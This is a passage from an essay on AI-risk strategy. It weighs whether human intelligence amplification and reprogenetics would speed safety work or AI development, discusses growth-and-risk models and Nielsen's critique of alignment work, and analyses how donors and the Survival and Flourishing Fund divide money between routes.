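The test works well against some objections. If someone fears that cleverer people would get bored more easily, we can fairly ask whether they would want everyone to be slightly less clever.

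The argument doesn't settle a question about relative speeds, where the danger depends on which kind of work finishes first. In the example, halving both speeds would mean that safety work takes 60 years and AI takes 40. AI is finished first at half speed, at today's speed and at double speed, so a critic can deny that slowing down or speeding up would help without claiming that today's level is special. With the 15-year law, slower thinking would be safer, because advanced AI would arrive 25 years after the law instead of five. A critic who believes slower thinking is safer rejects the first line of Benson-Tilsen's proof. Most people would probably accept that line, but perhaps only because less intelligence would mean worse medicine and more poverty, which are different harms from the danger of AI.

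Bostrom and Ord accept that a change can be bad because of the harm done while society adjusts to it. They reply that this harm would occur only once, while the benefits of greater intelligence would be permanent. That reply fails if the adjustment period could itself end in extinction. Bostrom and Ord add in a footnote that their reversal test is less conclusive for very large changes. Creating people seven standard deviations above the mean would be such a change. Clarke (2016) argues that the test is useful in fewer situations than Bostrom and Ord thought, and that they overlooked one way of answering it.

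### Would extra insight help safety most?

Benson-Tilsen's better argument is that extra brainpower should help good outcomes more than bad ones if good outcomes depend more on foresight. He thinks an AI that wreaks havoc is much easier to build than one that benefits people, just as anyone with a knife can cut into a patient, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do next. Developers can also learn to build powerful AI from repeated failures, whereas he expects only one attempt at controlling it.

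In the sequel, *HIA and X-risk part 2*, he argued against his own position by listing every reason he could think of why amplification might raise the risk. He doesn't believe many of them, at least as stated, but some give him real pause. One concerns what he calls Red and Blue research. Red research scales up methods that already work, using huge data centres, and needs money and chips more than new ideas. Blue research looks for new ideas about intelligence, and people can do it on ordinary computers. Amplified people would speed up Blue research more than Red, and governments would have trouble even detecting Blue research.

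Which argument is stronger depends on the kind of research that produces advanced AI. If scaling is enough, extra insight would do little to speed up AI but could help safety a lot. If important ideas are missing, extra insight would speed up both. This is a problem for reprogenetics, because the children could help only if advanced AI still hasn't arrived in the 2040s. One likely reason for such a delay is that scaling wasn't enough, and progress in AI would then depend on the kind of insight that amplified people supply. Another is a long pause, and Blue research is the part of AI development most likely to continue in secret during one.

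Benson-Tilsen also suspects that AI development can use new talent more easily than alignment research can. Developers have working systems to improve, can test many ideas in parallel, and can combine one new training method with many existing designs. Alignment researchers mostly learn what won't work, and newcomers have to understand those limits before they can contribute. He compares this to P versus NP, a problem in computer science where theorists have shown that whole classes of proof strategies can't work. Alignment would therefore gain mainly from extremely able people, while AI development would also gain from moderately able ones.

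The last point is less damaging than it looks, because even a modest programme adds proportionally more of the people alignment needs. A three-point rise in everyone's IQ would nearly double the number of people above 145 but increase the number above 115 by only about a third. Anthropic's comparison of training methods also suggests that alignment researchers can now run more experiments in parallel than Benson-Tilsen allows, although he doubts that experiments on current systems reveal much about advanced ones.

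A separate worry is that IQ leaves out wisdom. Benson-Tilsen imagines a three-year-old who suddenly gains an adult's strength, which would be disastrous unless the child also gained an adult's self-control. A commenter on the sequel estimated that about 11 million people have IQs above 145, and later cut this to roughly six or seven million. Almost none of them are trying to reduce the risk from AI. The commenter concludes that strategic competence has surprisingly little to do with intelligence, and that amplification could create new strategic problems without helping anyone solve them.

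A rare choice can still depend strongly on intelligence, so that conclusion goes too far. Suppose 300 of the 3,000 people in AI safety belong to this very able group. Then about one in 22,000 of the group would work in AI safety, compared with one in three million of everybody else. But the same calculation for people who build AI might show an equally strong link with intelligence, in which case raising intelligence would not change the balance between the two fields. This possibility is a reason to prefer programmes that improve judgement to ones that raise only IQ, provided the improvement lasts outside the classroom.

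### Abundance and recruitment

People want advanced AI largely because they hope it will cure diseases, extend lives and make goods cheap. Benson-Tilsen argues that if millions of human geniuses were already doing this, people would have less reason to take risks with AI, and companies would find it harder to justify those risks in public. He adds that richer societies can afford more oversight, and cites the centuries-long trend towards less war and more generous welfare.

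A model by the economist Chad Jones gives this some support. According to *AI acceleration*, a newsletter article, Jones finds that people who care a lot about risk should be very cautious about AI, and that even infinite wealth might not justify risking extinction. The exception is AI that helps people live longer. If human researchers had already extended lives, there would be much less reason for that exception.

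But AI's mathematical results suggest that it is likely to deliver many of these benefits first. If AI systems cure diseases before the amplified children grow up, the public will associate abundance with AI and may want more of it. Companies also build AI for profit and prestige, and general prosperity doesn't remove either motive.

Benson-Tilsen himself lists a more direct problem, that rich AI companies would recruit many of the amplified people. Able students already join these companies despite prominent warnings about the danger. He also suggests that developers might hurry because they expect amplified people to replace or stop them, and that a government might rush to build AI if a rival kept amplification to itself. Such a rush could begin as soon as a programme looked likely to succeed, decades before it produced any researchers.

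The recruitment problem could turn out either way. By Olson's count, people in safety roles make up 3.4% of staff at the major AI companies. If amplified people chose jobs in the same proportions, safety staff and other staff would grow by the same percentage. The table shows what would happen if enough of them joined to double the total workforce.

| Share of recruits who choose safety | Growth in safety staff | Growth in other staff |
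|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.3 times | 2.0 times |
| 3.4% | 2.0 times | 2.0 times |
| 10% | 3.9 times | 1.9 times |

Because the AI-safety field is so small, a modest shift in career choices, toward it or away from it, makes a large difference. Benson-Tilsen suspects that some gifted children turn to AI because other children bully them or because they have no equals to work with, and that they would choose differently if they grew up among many others like them. He calls this quite speculative. A researcher could start to test it now by asking people in AI safety and in AI development how they came to their work, which would cost very little.

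### Wiser leaders and slower regulators

Most leaders of AI research don't want everyone to die, so Benson-Tilsen thinks smarter leaders might be safer. Someone who understands exponential growth well is afraid after the first thousand cases of a pandemic, while others see only a small number. A smarter AI developer might likewise see the danger of AI systems long before it was obvious. If many plainly more able people said that nobody should build such systems, developers would find it harder to dismiss them.

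But able people don't reliably agree on this question. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) describes an enormous gap between distinguished scientists who fear superintelligence and others who dismiss the fear. He attributes it mainly to sincere differences in their assumptions, which more intelligence wouldn't necessarily resolve. Benson-Tilsen concedes that very smart people can talk themselves into false beliefs, though he thinks this gets harder as a danger becomes concrete. In the sequel, he adds that the first amplified people might form a close community, make the same mistakes as one another and be overconfident, and that everyone else might trust them too much.

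Regulators are likely to fall behind AI research. Benson-Tilsen points out that new laws require patient explanation, time for the public to take in the danger, and attention from busy politicians. Better ideas would speed up very little of this, and most of the people involved would not be amplified. Research could then reach a point where regulators can no longer control it, much as they have lost control of tax evasion and pirated films. The 15-year law in the example illustrates this problem. It seems the most serious item on his list because it follows from how governments already work, whereas the hope for wiser leaders depends on very able people reaching the right conclusion.

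There are quicker ways to get better leadership. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends making it more likely that the politicians and company heads with the most power over superintelligence are responsible, competent and accountable. It adds that people can improve slow-moving institutions only if they start before AI progress becomes extremely fast. Institutional reform has one of the better differential effects among the human-capability programmes because it speeds up work that otherwise lags behind.

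### Does faster progress lower the total risk?

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom separates two kinds of risk. A state risk lasts as long as people remain in a dangerous situation, such as a world with nuclear weapons and no reliable way to prevent their use. A step risk comes from making a transition, and hurrying doesn't necessarily reduce it, just as crossing a minefield twice as fast doesn't halve the danger. *Superintelligence 27*, from an online reading group on the book, reports that he thinks the state risks before advanced AI are low compared with the step risk of creating it.

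Bostrom still sees a good case for cognitive enhancement. He expects it to bring advanced AI sooner, but also to leave people better prepared, because enhanced people would have more foresight. Like Benson-Tilsen's argument about insight, this assumes that enhancement would speed up preparation more than it speeds up AI, and both arguments are weaker if AI progress also depends on new ideas. Bostrom's view of timing has since changed. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026) describes his recent working paper as a mathematical case for cautious acceleration towards superintelligence, in contrast to the book's precautionary stance.

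The economics paper *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) models the effect of faster progress. It starts with a case in which the yearly risk of catastrophe depends only on the level of technology, so moving faster shortens the time people spend at each dangerous level. For example, if one stage of technology carries a 1% yearly risk and lasts 30 years, people have a 74% chance of getting through it. If progress goes twice as fast, the stage lasts 15 years and the chance rises to 86%.

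Their fuller model adds a government that can give up some consumption for safety. As people become richer, an extra purchase matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they spend more on safety. Risk first rises with technology and then falls. In one simulation, civilisation has about a 65% chance of surviving from today onwards, and a sudden ten-year leap in technology raises this by about 0.7 percentage points. This supports Benson-Tilsen's claim that abundance reduces risk, though the effect is small.

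The result depends on every kind of technology speeding up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which the yearly hazard is the level of technology multiplied by a protection factor, 1 ÷ (1 + t)². This factor improves only with calendar time t, like the law that takes 15 years whatever happens. The chance of survival is about 37% if technology stays at its starting level of 1, and about 14% if it grows as the square root of 1 + t. If technology grows in proportion to 1 + t or faster, catastrophe is certain.

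Trammell and Aschenbrenner also consider risks that come from developing a technology rather than having it. If each new technology carries a fixed risk whenever it arrives, going faster brings the danger forward without changing its size. Advanced AI seems closer to this case than to a dangerous period that people can shorten by moving faster. Trammell and Aschenbrenner caution that their more optimistic results assume good policy, and that bad enough policy could reverse them. In a later version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), they conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically above zero and may be high. That is a reason not to want stagnation, but it doesn't show that speeding up AI in particular would be safe.

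### The same test for alignment research

Narrow projects can fail the test too. Nielsen argues that much alignment work brings dangerous AI closer. His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Christiano developed it from the mid-2010s to make models behave as people want. It made ChatGPT much politer than earlier chatbots, which helped the product succeed. That success helped start a very expensive race towards superintelligence.

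Nielsen calls this kind of work market-supplied safety, because companies will pay for it anyway. He thinks one more person should almost never choose it over working on governance, a slowdown, or defences outside the companies. He compares alignment to arm strength in a swimmer, who needs stronger arms to reach the Olympics but would swim worse after training nothing else.

Nielsen's two main claims weaken each other. If companies would have done the work anyway, one extra researcher adds little to safety but also does little to speed up AI. The charge of harm best fits early, original work that nobody else was about to do, as Christiano's may have been. For an ordinary post in a crowded team, Nielsen has shown only that the value may be low, which is a much milder criticism.

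Suppose, in the earlier example, that a project saves two years of safety work and brings AI forward by one year. Safety then takes 28 years and AI takes 19, so the gap narrows from ten years to nine. The project helps safety work catch up, but it also cuts the law's margin from five years to four. A monitor that makes a product easier to sell also brings AI forward. A theoretical result that matters only for much stronger systems does so less, and regulation may slow AI down.

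Nielsen applies the same reasoning to human enhancement and thinks enhancement would probably increase the danger. His deeper fear is what he calls a recipe for ruin, a cheap and simple technology that could kill most people. More intelligence, in people or machines, makes someone more likely to discover one. Benson-Tilsen replies in effect that widely shared abilities also strengthen the majority who want to restrain the few who would do harm. That works only where defence can keep up with attack. Nielsen gives the example of fire, which one person can start for free. In 2014 the United States spent an estimated $273 billion on fire protection and still lost $55 billion to fire.

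Nielsen suggests asking whether a piece of work makes AI companies more powerful or builds ability elsewhere in society. Institutional reform does well by this test. Decision tools do less well if they run on models rented from AI companies, because every ministry that adopts such a tool becomes a customer of those companies.

### Ethical objections to reprogenetics

A programme could have a good differential effect and still be morally wrong. Bostrom and Ord discuss only consequences and leave open the possibility that some actions are wrong whatever their results.

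Inequality is one of the most common objections to reprogenetics. Rich parents would probably use it first, and their children might gain a lasting advantage over everyone else. Benson-Tilsen agrees that society has a strong interest in equal access once the expensive early stages are over, and he assumes open access throughout his argument. But free clinics alone wouldn't make the benefits equal, because current genetic scores are less accurate for people without European ancestry. Better data could reduce that gap, but somebody would have to pay to collect it before the technology spread.

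Some critics make almost the opposite complaint, that nobody would gain if everyone became more intelligent. Bostrom and Ord quote a bioethicist who asks what status Oxford and Cambridge would have if everybody could go there. They answer that intelligence does more than help people compete, since a cure for a disease is valuable whoever finds it. This answer is convincing for AI risk, because a method for controlling AI is just as useful even if other people could also have discovered it.

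The link to eugenics is more serious. In the 20th century, governments in several countries forcibly sterilised people they considered unfit, often because of supposed low intelligence. Defenders of reprogenetics reply that parents would make the choices and the state would force nobody. This is an important difference, but parents may still feel they have no real choice if most other families use the technology. People with disabilities may also see the project as a judgement on their lives. Benson-Tilsen himself considers regimes that force people to use amplification, and thinks such regimes might then force those people to work on AI. Nielsen fears that companies or regulators could use brain interfaces to reshape how people think.

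The children can't consent either. Parents make many choices for their children, such as where they live and how they learn, but few choose a genome in the hope that the child will help with a particular global problem. Benson-Tilsen worries that some parents would try to enlist their children in their causes, which could be reckless technology as easily as AI safety.

The safeguards that answer these objections also limit what reprogenetics can do about AI. Under open access, nobody can reserve the technology for families who care about safety, a restriction Benson-Tilsen considers unfair and largely unworkable. If the children are free to choose their careers, nobody can direct them away from AI companies. Funders could still pay for good schools, honest teaching about the risks and well-paid safety jobs, but they would have to accept that many of the children might decide to build AI.

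## How should effort be divided when these questions stay unsettled?

Donors and researchers have to divide their effort before anyone knows when advanced AI will arrive, how hard alignment is, or what a more capable generation would choose to work on. The best split depends on how likely they think the different possibilities are, how quickly returns diminish on each route, and what other people already fund. It can therefore differ between a small donor and a whole community, even if they hold the same beliefs.

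### The rule for a whole community

A community gets the most from a fixed budget when the last dollar spent on each route it funds does equal good. If the last dollar does more good in human capability programmes than in targeted safety projects, shifting money to the programmes increases the total good. If returns diminish, each shift adds less than the one before, and the gains stop when the last dollar does equal good in both. A route should get nothing if even its first dollar would do less good than the last dollar spent elsewhere.

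Take an invented case with logarithmic returns. Advanced AI comes soon with probability 0.7, and then narrow work is worth 10 and human capability 0. If AI comes late, they are worth 4 and 10. The expected worths are:

Narrow work = 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2

Human capability = 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 10 = 3

Under logarithmic returns, a route's marginal value is its expected worth divided by the effort it receives. The best split makes the two routes' marginal values equal, which means dividing effort in proportion to expected worth. Narrow work should therefore get 8.2 ÷ 11.2, or about 73%, and human capability about 27%. If the probability of early arrival is 0.9, the expected worths become 9.4 and 1, and the best split is about 90% to 10%.

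A community that is 90% sure AI will come soon would therefore still spend a tenth of its budget on work that is useless if AI does come soon. Even a community that isn't cautious by temperament would do this, because the first dollars spent on an approach with little funding do a lot of good in the one case in ten where AI comes later.

The inputs are easy to dispute, so it helps to see how far each one moves the answer.

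| Assumption changed | Narrow work | Human capability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 27% |
| AI comes soon with probability 0.5 | 58% | 42% |
| Probability 0.9 | 90% | 10% |
| Probability 0.99 | 99% | 1% |
| The capability programme has one chance in four of working | 92% | 8% |
| One chance in four, and probability 0.9 | 97% | 3% |
| Narrow work is worth only a fifth as much | 35% | 65% |

If more capable people would on balance bring the danger closer, the programme's worth is negative and its share of effort is zero. The logarithm also gives some share to anything with positive worth, which is one more reason to distrust it for very small budgets.

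Rethink Priorities, a research group, uses a similar method for its Cross-Cause Fund, which divides donations among causes that have no common unit of measurement. Its researchers state their assumptions and test how the recommendation changes with different inputs.

Small errors in the split do little harm. In the original case, a community that chose 85% to 15% would lose as much as if its budget had been cut by about 5%. At 95% to 5%, the loss is equivalent to a cut of about 23%, and at 99% to 1%, nearly half. Arguing over whether human capability should get 20% or 30% is therefore a poor use of time, but whether it gets 1% or 10% matters a good deal.

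### Why a small donor should give everything to one route

Suppose the community has already split $100 million 99 to 1 between targeted safety projects and human capability. The marginal values are then in the ratio 8.2 ÷ 99 to 3 ÷ 1, so the next dollar does about 36 times as much good in human capability. A donor with $100,000 who copied the ideal split would put $73,000 into safety projects, where each dollar does about a thirty-sixth as much good. She should give all of it to human capability, and so should anyone with less than about $35 million, because the marginal values aren't equal until human capability has about $36 million.

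The community shouldn't put its whole budget into human capability, as a small donor might, because that would abandon narrow work, which has the higher expected worth. Many small donors acting together can also overshoot. If a hundred donors with $1 million each followed this reasoning at once, human capability would end up with $101 million and narrow work with $99 million. The best split of that $200 million is about $54 million for human capability and $146 million for narrow work. The advice to a small donor is therefore good only while the totals she relies on are still accurate.

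In this example, a 99-to-1 split is right only for people who are about 99% sure that AI will come soon. The real ratio of AI-safety philanthropy to the one funding round for human enhancement is several hundred to one, which would require more than 99.7% certainty. That comparison depends on who counts as working on amplification, which is hard to decide, and it assumes that the programme works. But people whose only reason for ignoring slow programmes is short timelines should check whether they are that sure.

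### How separate donors end up in the same place

Benson-Tilsen thinks this kind of imbalance is a collective mistake that arises even when every donor is right about the two routes. Nobody can evaluate every cause, so each donor sensibly picks the one that looks most important, and few check what others have already funded. If a hundred donors all accept the invented probabilities and each funds the route more likely to matter, all the money goes to narrow work, and human capability gets nothing instead of the 27% they would have agreed on together.

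He says donors can't easily check because nobody has written the overall portfolio down "in any 1 place or in any 10 places". That is less true now that Manifund's *Trace* gathers AI-safety grants from public sources into one database. Donors can use it to find crowded and empty areas of AI safety, but it is little help in seeing how much money goes to reprogenetics or forecasting courses.

Donors also hold back in the hope that others will pay. An investor wants to be first into a good company, but according to Lightcone Commons, a new platform for philanthropists, a donor would rather be last, because if others pay for a project, she can spend her own money on things that only she cares about. When several donors wait for each other, a project they all like can go unfunded. The platform divides a project's cost among the donors who want it, in proportion to what each has given in that round.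 If one donor is giving $3 million and another $1 million, and both want a $400,000 project, they pay $300,000 and $100,000. Donors can also see where everyone's money would go before they commit any. This solves the waiting problem for projects that at least two funders want, but does much less for a route that nobody on the platform wants.

The timing of donations also matters. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that Coefficient Giving's next $40 billion a year depended on two stock-market listings. Anthropic has since gone public, according to Chen (2026) in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*. If even a tenth of that sum reached AI safety, philanthropic funding for the field would more than triple. Donors who prefer targeted safety projects therefore have reason to give before the money arrives, while undecided donors have more reason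 to look at approaches it is likely to miss.

But the money may not come. Chen asks how likely AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One commenter passed on Claude's estimate of 10% and would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that the largest AI-safety donors, including Jaan Tallinn, hold much of their wealth in AI. Another commenter thought this might not matter, since funding would be worth much less if AI had slowed down. That may be right for urgent safety work, but it's wrong for slow programmes, which are worth most if advanced AI arrives late. Donors whose fortunes depend on AI would have the least to give them then. Anyone who wants to support reprogenetics through the 2030s should probably sell some AI shares now or commit the money in advance.

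### "Play to your outs"

Benson-Tilsen is pessimistic about alignment and therefore advises playing to one's outs. In poker, an out is a card still in the deck that would turn a losing hand into a winning one. A player who can win only if the last card is a heart should play as though it will be, because his choices make no difference otherwise. Benson-Tilsen counts human intelligence amplification among the few outs left. He also thinks very short timelines are close to unwinnable unless alignment is easy, and sees this as a reason to focus more effort on futures where more time remains.

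The advice to favour long shots depends on knowing that small gains won't be enough. Suppose that surviving advanced AI takes some amount of preparation, and that the world has 4 units of it. A safe project would add 3 units for certain, and a long shot has a 5% chance of adding 6. If survival takes exactly 10 units, the safe project doesn't help, while the long shot raises the chance of survival by 5 percentage points. If the requirement is unknown and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20, the safe project raises that chance by 15 percentage points and the long shot by only 1.5.

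Someone as pessimistic as Benson-Tilsen can reasonably follow his advice. Most people are much less sure how hard alignment is, and for them ordinary safety work keeps most of its value. Applying the idea to only one route is also a problem, because worlds where AI comes soon and alignment is only moderately hard are winnable too. Narrow safety work could succeed in those worlds, and so could a pause, as Benson-Tilsen agrees.

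The advice also conflicts with the rule about equal marginal values, which applies only when returns diminish. If a programme achieves nothing until it reaches some minimum size, splitting effort can leave both routes too small to work, and backing one fully would be better. Early laboratory programmes in reprogenetics might have such a minimum, but forecasting courses don't, since one class of twenty civil servants is useful even if nobody pays for a second.

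### When neglect is a warning

A route may have few supporters because people examined it and judged it weak. A donor who always funds the route with the fewest supporters will back many bad ideas, including some that better-informed people have already rejected. The few people who stay with such a route are also those who were most optimistic about it, so their estimates of what it can achieve will tend to be too high.

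How much this should worry a donor depends on why the others said no. If twenty funders each rejected amplification after separately examining the biology, that is strong evidence against it. If all twenty rejected it because they expect AI within ten years, their decisions rest on a single judgement, which a donor can assess herself. Benson-Tilsen attributes the neglect to short timelines and a taboo, which he thinks is weaker than people suppose. Neither reason concerns whether the technology would work. He is hardly neutral, though, and a donor could check his account by asking a few funders and stem-cell biologists why they stayed away. If they cite technical obstacles, the case for amplification is weaker.

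AI-safety researchers have a similar disagreement about their own field. In *Dan Braun's Shortform*, Braun (2026) wishes the typical safety researcher would take on much more ambitious problems, and thinks job and funding incentives discourage it. One commenter welcomed some ambitious work but argued that trying to reverse-engineer neural networks had probably been bad for the field because of what the researchers involved could have done instead. On this view, the work was a mistake even though it was ambitious and later became popular. A donor can learn little from whether work is ambitious or neglected until somebody has compared it with the alternatives.

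### What the Survival and Flourishing Fund did

One funder has divided money between the two routes. For 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, with Tallinn as the donor, planned to give $14–28 million in its main round and $2–4 million in a separate round for human self-enhancement and empowerment. Two more rounds, on climate change and animal welfare, have $2–4 million each. The organisers wanted the three themed rounds to reach work that earlier rounds might not have supported. They describe enhancing human intelligence as an alternative way for people to keep pace with AI.

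Within a round, the fund uses what it calls the S-Process, short for simulation process. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes the version it used that year:

1. Evaluators, called Recommenders, estimate how much good the first dollar to each applicant would do and how quickly that value falls as the applicant gets more.
2. They discuss the applications and adjust their numbers.
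3. The donor draws similar curves for the Recommenders, showing how much he values letting each of them direct the next dollar.
4. A program simulates the spending in small steps. Each step goes to the Recommender with the highest remaining value, who passes it to the applicant she values most.
5. The donor can adjust the final amounts.

In a simple case, two Recommenders direct $1 million between them. The donor values the first dollar directed by Ada at 10 and the first directed by Ben at 6, and each value falls linearly to zero as the amount that person directs reaches $2 million. The program applies the community's rule to people's judgement instead of causes. It gives Ada dollars until her value has dropped to Ben's, then alternates between them. Ada ends up directing $875,000 and Ben $125,000, and the next dollar directed by either would be worth about 5.6.

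Recommenders don't vote on projects, so one Recommender can fund a project that another considers worthless. The Survival and Flourishing Fund designed the process this way to favour projects that at least one Recommender is excited about over projects that everyone finds acceptable, according to its *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement*. In 2025, for example, Ovelle Bio, a fertility company, received $667,000. Recommenders on the main track supplied $559,000 of this, and those on the two specialised tracks supplied nothing.

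This suits neglected routes, which rarely have broad support, but it also rewards overconfidence. If twelve Recommenders judge a project of average quality and their errors are independent, the most enthusiastic will on average overrate it by about 1.6 times the typical error. Discussion should catch some of these errors. The 2025 round also included a simulated "Synthetic Mean Recommender", which averaged everyone's curves, but it accounted for only $3.58 million of the $34.33 million recommended.

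Each theme in the S-Process has its own budget and its own Recommenders, so the process didn't determine how much to spend on human enhancement in 2026. Recommenders judging AI-safety applications can't take money from the enhancement round or add to it. A reserved budget keeps a small field from being outbid every time, but the last dollar may do far more good in one round than in another.

The enhancement round gets one-eighth of the two rounds' combined budget at both the low and the high end of the plan. In the invented example, somebody about 87% sure that AI will come soon would choose the same split. This is mostly a coincidence, because the rounds don't correspond closely to the two routes. According to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), about $29 million of the previous year's money went to AI and about $2.5 million to biosecurity. The rest went to other causes, including fertility,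 longevity and forecasting, so some support for human capability already came through the ordinary process.

The fund's 2026 budget is also only 1–2% of what philanthropists expect to give to AI safety that year. By the small donor's logic, a funder of that size who accepted the example's numbers would put everything into human capability. Tallinn may well not accept them, and even if he did, he might still have reason to fund safety. So few people work on human capability that the field might not have $20 million worth of good projects, and a flexible donor can find safety projects that larger funders won't support.

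The choice of Recommenders will affect what the enhancement round achieves as much as the amount of money will. Benson-Tilsen, one of the Recommenders, has said he will set a high bar, and he prefers large gains, so a sound proposal for a modest gain would need another Recommender's support. He also told applicants that software tools would face a heavy burden of proof, so the round may not cover AI decision tools, which some donors may prefer to biology.

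The fund scheduled its main recommendations for September 2026 and those for the enhancement round for the end of November, with payments for the latter by the end of March 2027. It has often directed more money than it planned. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* lists eleven rounds from 2019 to 2024. Most exceeded the estimate, once by a factor of two, and none fell below it. In 2025 the Recommenders on one specialised track directed $13.99 million against a plan of $2–4 million, while those on the other directed $1.8 million, slightly below the same plan. The enhancement round could therefore differ a lot from its planned $2–4 million, and the one-eighth the fund intended may not be what it spends.

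### One person's choice

One person can't effectively split a career 73% to alignment and 27% to stem cells. A community can reach a good split if different people specialise, and each of them has to consider both a route's marginal value and how much they could personally contribute to it. In the 99-to-1 example, work on human capability has 36 times the marginal value of work on alignment. A machine-learning engineer should still stay in her present job if she would achieve only a fiftieth as much in a biology laboratory, but a biologist who would be equally useful on both routes should go to the laboratory.

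Where a researcher can do the most good may depend on who would fill each post without her. Say she would produce 10 units of useful work a year in a safety post, and the runner-up would produce 8. By taking the post, she adds 2 units, plus whatever the runner-up then does elsewhere. If she would produce 5 units in an amplification project that can't find anyone else, she may do more good there. The safety post is better if the runner-up would do enough useful safety work elsewhere. She can ask employers how strong the other candidates are, and many will tell her.

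People are often unsure whether they would be good at the new work, and a short trial can be far more useful than a guess. Suppose someone who now produces 10 units a year thinks he has a 30% chance of producing 20 after switching and a 70% chance of producing only 4. Switching without a trial would give him 8.8 a year on average, so he should stay. But suppose he could find out which it is through six months of unproductive trial work, and return to his old job if it went badly. The table gives his expected output over the time that remains.

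| Time left | Stay | Switch blind | Six-month trial | One-month trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 100 | 88 | 124 | 129 |
| 2 years | 20 | 17.6 | 19.5 | 25 |

The six-month trial is well worth doing if ten years are left, but not if only two are. With two years left, a one-month trial is still worth doing if it is just as informative. In practice a month will be less informative than six, so the short trial needs to resemble the real work closely. A programmer could try to reproduce a published alignment experiment and ask the original researchers what they think of the result. A biologist could write a critical review of one step in Benson-Tilsen's road map, which would be useful to others even if she then decided against the field. Someone drawn to decision tools could build a rough version for one office and count how many people still use it a month later.

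Funders also commit money in stages. The Survival and Flourishing Fund makes Speculation Grants, which usually reach an organisation within a month of approval, while a full round takes six to eight months. Ovelle Bio had $305,000 in these grants before the Recommenders in the 2025 round settled on $667,000. The Mathematical Metaphysics Institute had $235,000, but the Recommenders later judged that $85,000 would have been right. Over the whole round, early grants exceeded the final recommendations by $0.59 million, a modest cost for faster funding. An individual seeking this funding needs a charity to act as fiscal sponsor, because the fund doesn't support independent researchers directly.

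After a trial, people should take on commitments roughly in order of how hard they are to undo, such as a year's contract before a doctorate. A doctorate in stem-cell biology makes sense only for someone who expects the skill to matter in the 2030s or would be happy using it in medicine. Braun's remarks about incentives suggest that people who take a risky route for the community's sake suffer the consequences themselves if it fails. Funders who want more people to take such routes could offer longer contracts.

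It's easier to notice that a choice was wrong if one has written down in advance what would count against it, with a date for checking. Signs that should prompt a second look include:

- **Personal results.** After the agreed period, experienced people in the field don't find the work useful.
- **Other people's moves.** A large funder enters amplification, or a safety team can't fill its posts. Either one weakens the case for leaving safety work.
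- **AI judgement.** AI systems start to design evaluations that METR's staff would actually use. Slow programmes then lose much of their value, and so may some research jobs in AI safety.
- **A lasting halt.** Governments agree on a moratorium they can verify. People with skills in reproductive biology should then reconsider a move to reprogenetics.
- **Laboratory progress.** A team solves the epigenetic problem in making eggs from stem cells, or several good teams fail at it for years.

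Forecasts of advanced AI change so quickly that one month's news is usually too little to act on. Someone who switched fields each time the forecasts changed would spend most of the remaining time retraining.
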